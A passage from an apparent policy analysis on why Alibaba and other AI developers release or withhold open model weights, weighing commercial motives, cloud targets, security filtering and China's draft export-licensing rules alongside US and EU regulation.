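Developers who worry about hacking can also remove attack material from the training data instead of withholding the weights. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that this is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though he added that no method removes the risk completely. The better this filtering works, the less a company needs to withhold the weights for safety, and the harder it is to explain Alibaba's decision in November by safety alone.

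### Alibaba's decision in November

The commercial account also doesn't easily explain why Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which had ranked fourth among all models when it went on sale in October, had been free to download since 4 November. Even in Alibaba's launch charts, reproduced by TecAdmin, Qwen4-Max had no clear lead over K3.1 Pro. The price rule from section 2 implies that Alibaba had little to lose by publishing the weights. Cloud sales, the cost of running the model, security worries and official pressure could each help explain why it didn't.

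Cloud sales are the best documented of these. Three days after the launch, Wu told investors that Alibaba still aimed for $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers in 2030, at a margin above 20%, according to a transcript in CFi.CN's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026). The margin in the September quarter was 14.5%. According to Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026), recurring sales to outside customers were about 37 billion yuan in that quarter, which is roughly $22 billion a year. That figure leaves out equipment sales, but even with them, Alibaba has to multiply its cloud revenue several times in about four years to reach its target.

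Investors were impatient too. Alibaba's shares had fallen by about 40% during 2026, and the company had a net cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan in the quarter, mostly because of spending on cloud infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*.

But Alibaba was under much the same pressure in August, when it released the weights of a flagship. The $100 billion target already existed in the spring, so it can't explain why the policy changed between August and November. The accounts also don't show that the August release hurt sales. Revenue from outside cloud customers grew by 64% in the quarter that included the release, faster than in the quarter before. The weights were available for less than two months of that quarter, and Alibaba doesn't report what each model earns, so the release could have raised or lowered sales.

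A shortage of machines may have mattered more by November. On the same call, Wu lowered the cloud growth forecast for the next financial year from 50% to between 30% and 45%, and indicated that the long-term target for data centres might come down, according to Wang (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*. Moonshot is also short of machines, and it benefits when other hosts serve the customers it would have to turn away. Alibaba, however, could have reasoned that if it can sell every hour of computing it has, it earns more from a model that nobody else can offer than from one that a rival host could discount. No public statement shows that Alibaba made this calculation.

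The cost of running models is a problem for Alibaba, but it is a weaker explanation for keeping its flagship closed. The division that includes its AI laboratory and the Qwen app lost 10.5 billion yuan in the quarter, three times as much as a year earlier, and Exame reports that Alibaba blamed this partly on the cost of answering the app's users. That would explain why the company built a flagship that uses a quarter fewer weights at each step. It doesn't explain why Alibaba withheld the weights, because doing so doesn't make answers cheaper to produce.

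The evidence on security is mixed. Alibaba removed attack material from the training data and launched the model soon after Cohere's finding and the CrowdStrike report. Ding and Anderson describe the withheld weights and the new safeguards together but quote nobody at Alibaba who connects the two. Filtering matters more for open models than for closed ones (section 3), so Alibaba may have filtered the data for the smaller Qwen4 models, which it planned to publish. It may also have been preparing for new Chinese rules.

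China's Ministry of Commerce held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in mid-2026 about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report discussed in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. The participants considered limits on both open and closed models, and two of Reuters' sources said any limits might apply only to future models.

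Transpacifica doubted that such pressure explained Alibaba's closures in the spring, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing their best models. The same reasoning applies to November, when Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. Twelve days earlier Moonshot, under the same government, had published K3.1 Pro, a larger model. Alibaba is a much bigger company and may respond more readily to an official hint than a start-up would, but nobody has reported that officials asked it to close the model.

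Of the four explanations, only cloud sales is backed by a documented target that a closed flagship would help meet. The target is evidence of an ongoing motive to charge for Qwen, but not of what changed in the autumn.

### Money as a reason to open

Companies clearly open models for commercial reasons, though the commercial account may seem to explain anything if it can explain both why Alibaba opened one flagship and why it closed the next. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes Chinese developers as fast followers that gave up revenue and gained trust, brand recognition and users around the world.

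The reply is that this works mainly for followers, which give up less revenue than a leader would (section 2). Every company in the table that opened a flagship was behind the best closed models at the time. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came closest to them, but closed models still ranked above it.

This makes the commercial account easier to test. It would be seriously weakened if a company with the best model overall and little else to sell published the weights, which no company has done in these cases. A release by a leader with a large advertising business would be less clear evidence, because Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that such a company loses nothing by giving its models away. Meta has never been far enough ahead to show whether it would give away the best model.

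Being behind isn't enough to make a company open its model, though. Alibaba trailed the leaders in November, Meta trailed them in April and xAI had retired Grok 3, yet all three withheld the weights. A company that is behind also needs something to gain from opening its model, such as winning back developers or attracting cloud customers. Alibaba had already got most of that benefit in August.

### Whether governments are stopping releases

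No government appears to have blocked an open release from these companies by early December 2026, but China has written rules that would allow it to.

On 16 October its commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposes additions to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by an international law firm, companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of any model that meets one of three conditions:

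- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities.

ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above the size limit, including Kimi K3 and both versions of Qwen3.8-Max. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max have since exceeded it too. No Chinese model was near the training limit. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

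The draft treats dangerous technology more strictly than valuable technology. It would ban the export of AI systems that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Frontier models would need only a licence, and the Commerce Ministry said in answers reproduced by ITHome that open releases would qualify for automatic licences, which it expects to approve almost as soon as a company files. Material already in the public domain would be exempt. A company could still publish a model the size of Qwen4-Max if it didn't fall under the ban on malicious code, so the draft gives developers a legal reason to filter attack data but little reason to withhold weights.

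Companies could sell foreigners access to a restricted closed model through an API or an app without an export licence, because the technology itself would stay in China. Installing the model on someone else's servers abroad would count as an export. Even with automatic licences, a Chinese company that publishes weights would have to do paperwork that one selling API access avoids, which slightly favours the approach Alibaba took in November.

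The licensing rules are not yet law. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still calls them a proposal. Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required exporters to register before transferring any of the listed technologies. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives licensing model weights to foreign users as an example of such a transfer and stresses that registering is not the same as asking permission.

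Registration hasn't stopped open releases so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed their open releases within a week, according to a social media account of the state broadcaster quoted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro two weeks after that. The exemption covers anything already public, so companies had an incentive to rush out large models before the rules became final, as ChinaTalk pointed out. Alibaba could have done this with Qwen4-Max but didn't, which suggests that it didn't want to publish the model even without the rules.

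Beijing's reasons for the draft are also mixed. The ministry spoke of preventing misuse and keeping AI "under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk classed the rule on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property and the rule on hacking tools as protecting the state. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in the Asia-Pacific region, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly regards hacking ability as a strategic asset. A government can therefore withhold a model because it is valuable, as a company can. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models now but is making clear that it can.

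American proposals are less developed, and most are aimed at Chinese models:

- Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It was a draft, and it would also override state laws on AI.
- The Open-Source AI Leadership Act advanced in Congress in early September but had not become law. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026), so it would not stop an American company from publishing weights.
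- In November, officials discussed making companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, disclose their use of Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes this as a way to discourage use without new restrictions. It was unclear whether the plan would go further.

Zhou reported that by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, though it had limited what government agencies could buy.

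Only the Senate draft would clearly give Washington power over releases, and for open weights Washington would have to use that power before publication. Khawam (2026) makes the general point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so export controls can help only if governments apply them at the right points.

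The European Union's AI Act, law since 2024, doesn't forbid publishing weights. It exempts developers of general-purpose models under open licences from some documentation duties, but not from the duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest Chinese models are above that line, on ChinaTalk's figure, so a developer offering one in Europe would have to assess and reduce its serious risks. Developers can still release such models if they meet these duties, but they take on more legal risk if they are careless.

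### Why the cause matters

A company that holds back models for commercial reasons withholds what customers will pay for, which isn't always what could do harm. Alibaba left image input out of its August download because the feature was valuable, and Mistral once put a research-only licence on a model small enough for a phone. But anyone could download the unnamed open model that outscored Spark on Meta's biological tests. Its knowledge of biology probably had little commercial value, so its developer had no business reason to withhold the model.

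Commercial limits also end when they stop being profitable, whether or not the danger has passed. A company might sell access to a model that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, and keep the weights closed because the model earns well. If a rival publishes something nearly as good eight months later and customers leave, the company might open its model to win developers back while hospitals are still running the same software. A limit based on safety would have lasted until the hospitals had repaired it. AISI estimates that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. That delay is useful to defenders, but no company has promised to preserve it.

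China's draft has a similar weakness. The ministry says it will remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, but a model can remain just as useful to an attacker after newer models surpass it. The top-ten rule also counts usage, so ChinaTalk expects that it could catch weak but popular models.

The right policy depends on the motive too. The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting American laboratories from antitrust law if they commit to publishing capable models on a regular schedule. The protection would let them cooperate on security and on preventing copying, and independent evaluators would have to approve each model before its release. If companies withhold models mainly for money, the legal protection gives them a reason to publish. But if the main reason is danger, the schedule could push them to release models they should withhold, and the public would be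 relying on the evaluators to prevent that.

A company's decision to release or withhold the weights of a single model also isn't evidence of whether that model is dangerous. A government that relies on companies to withhold dangerous weights voluntarily is in practice relying on their models to stay ahead of free competing models.
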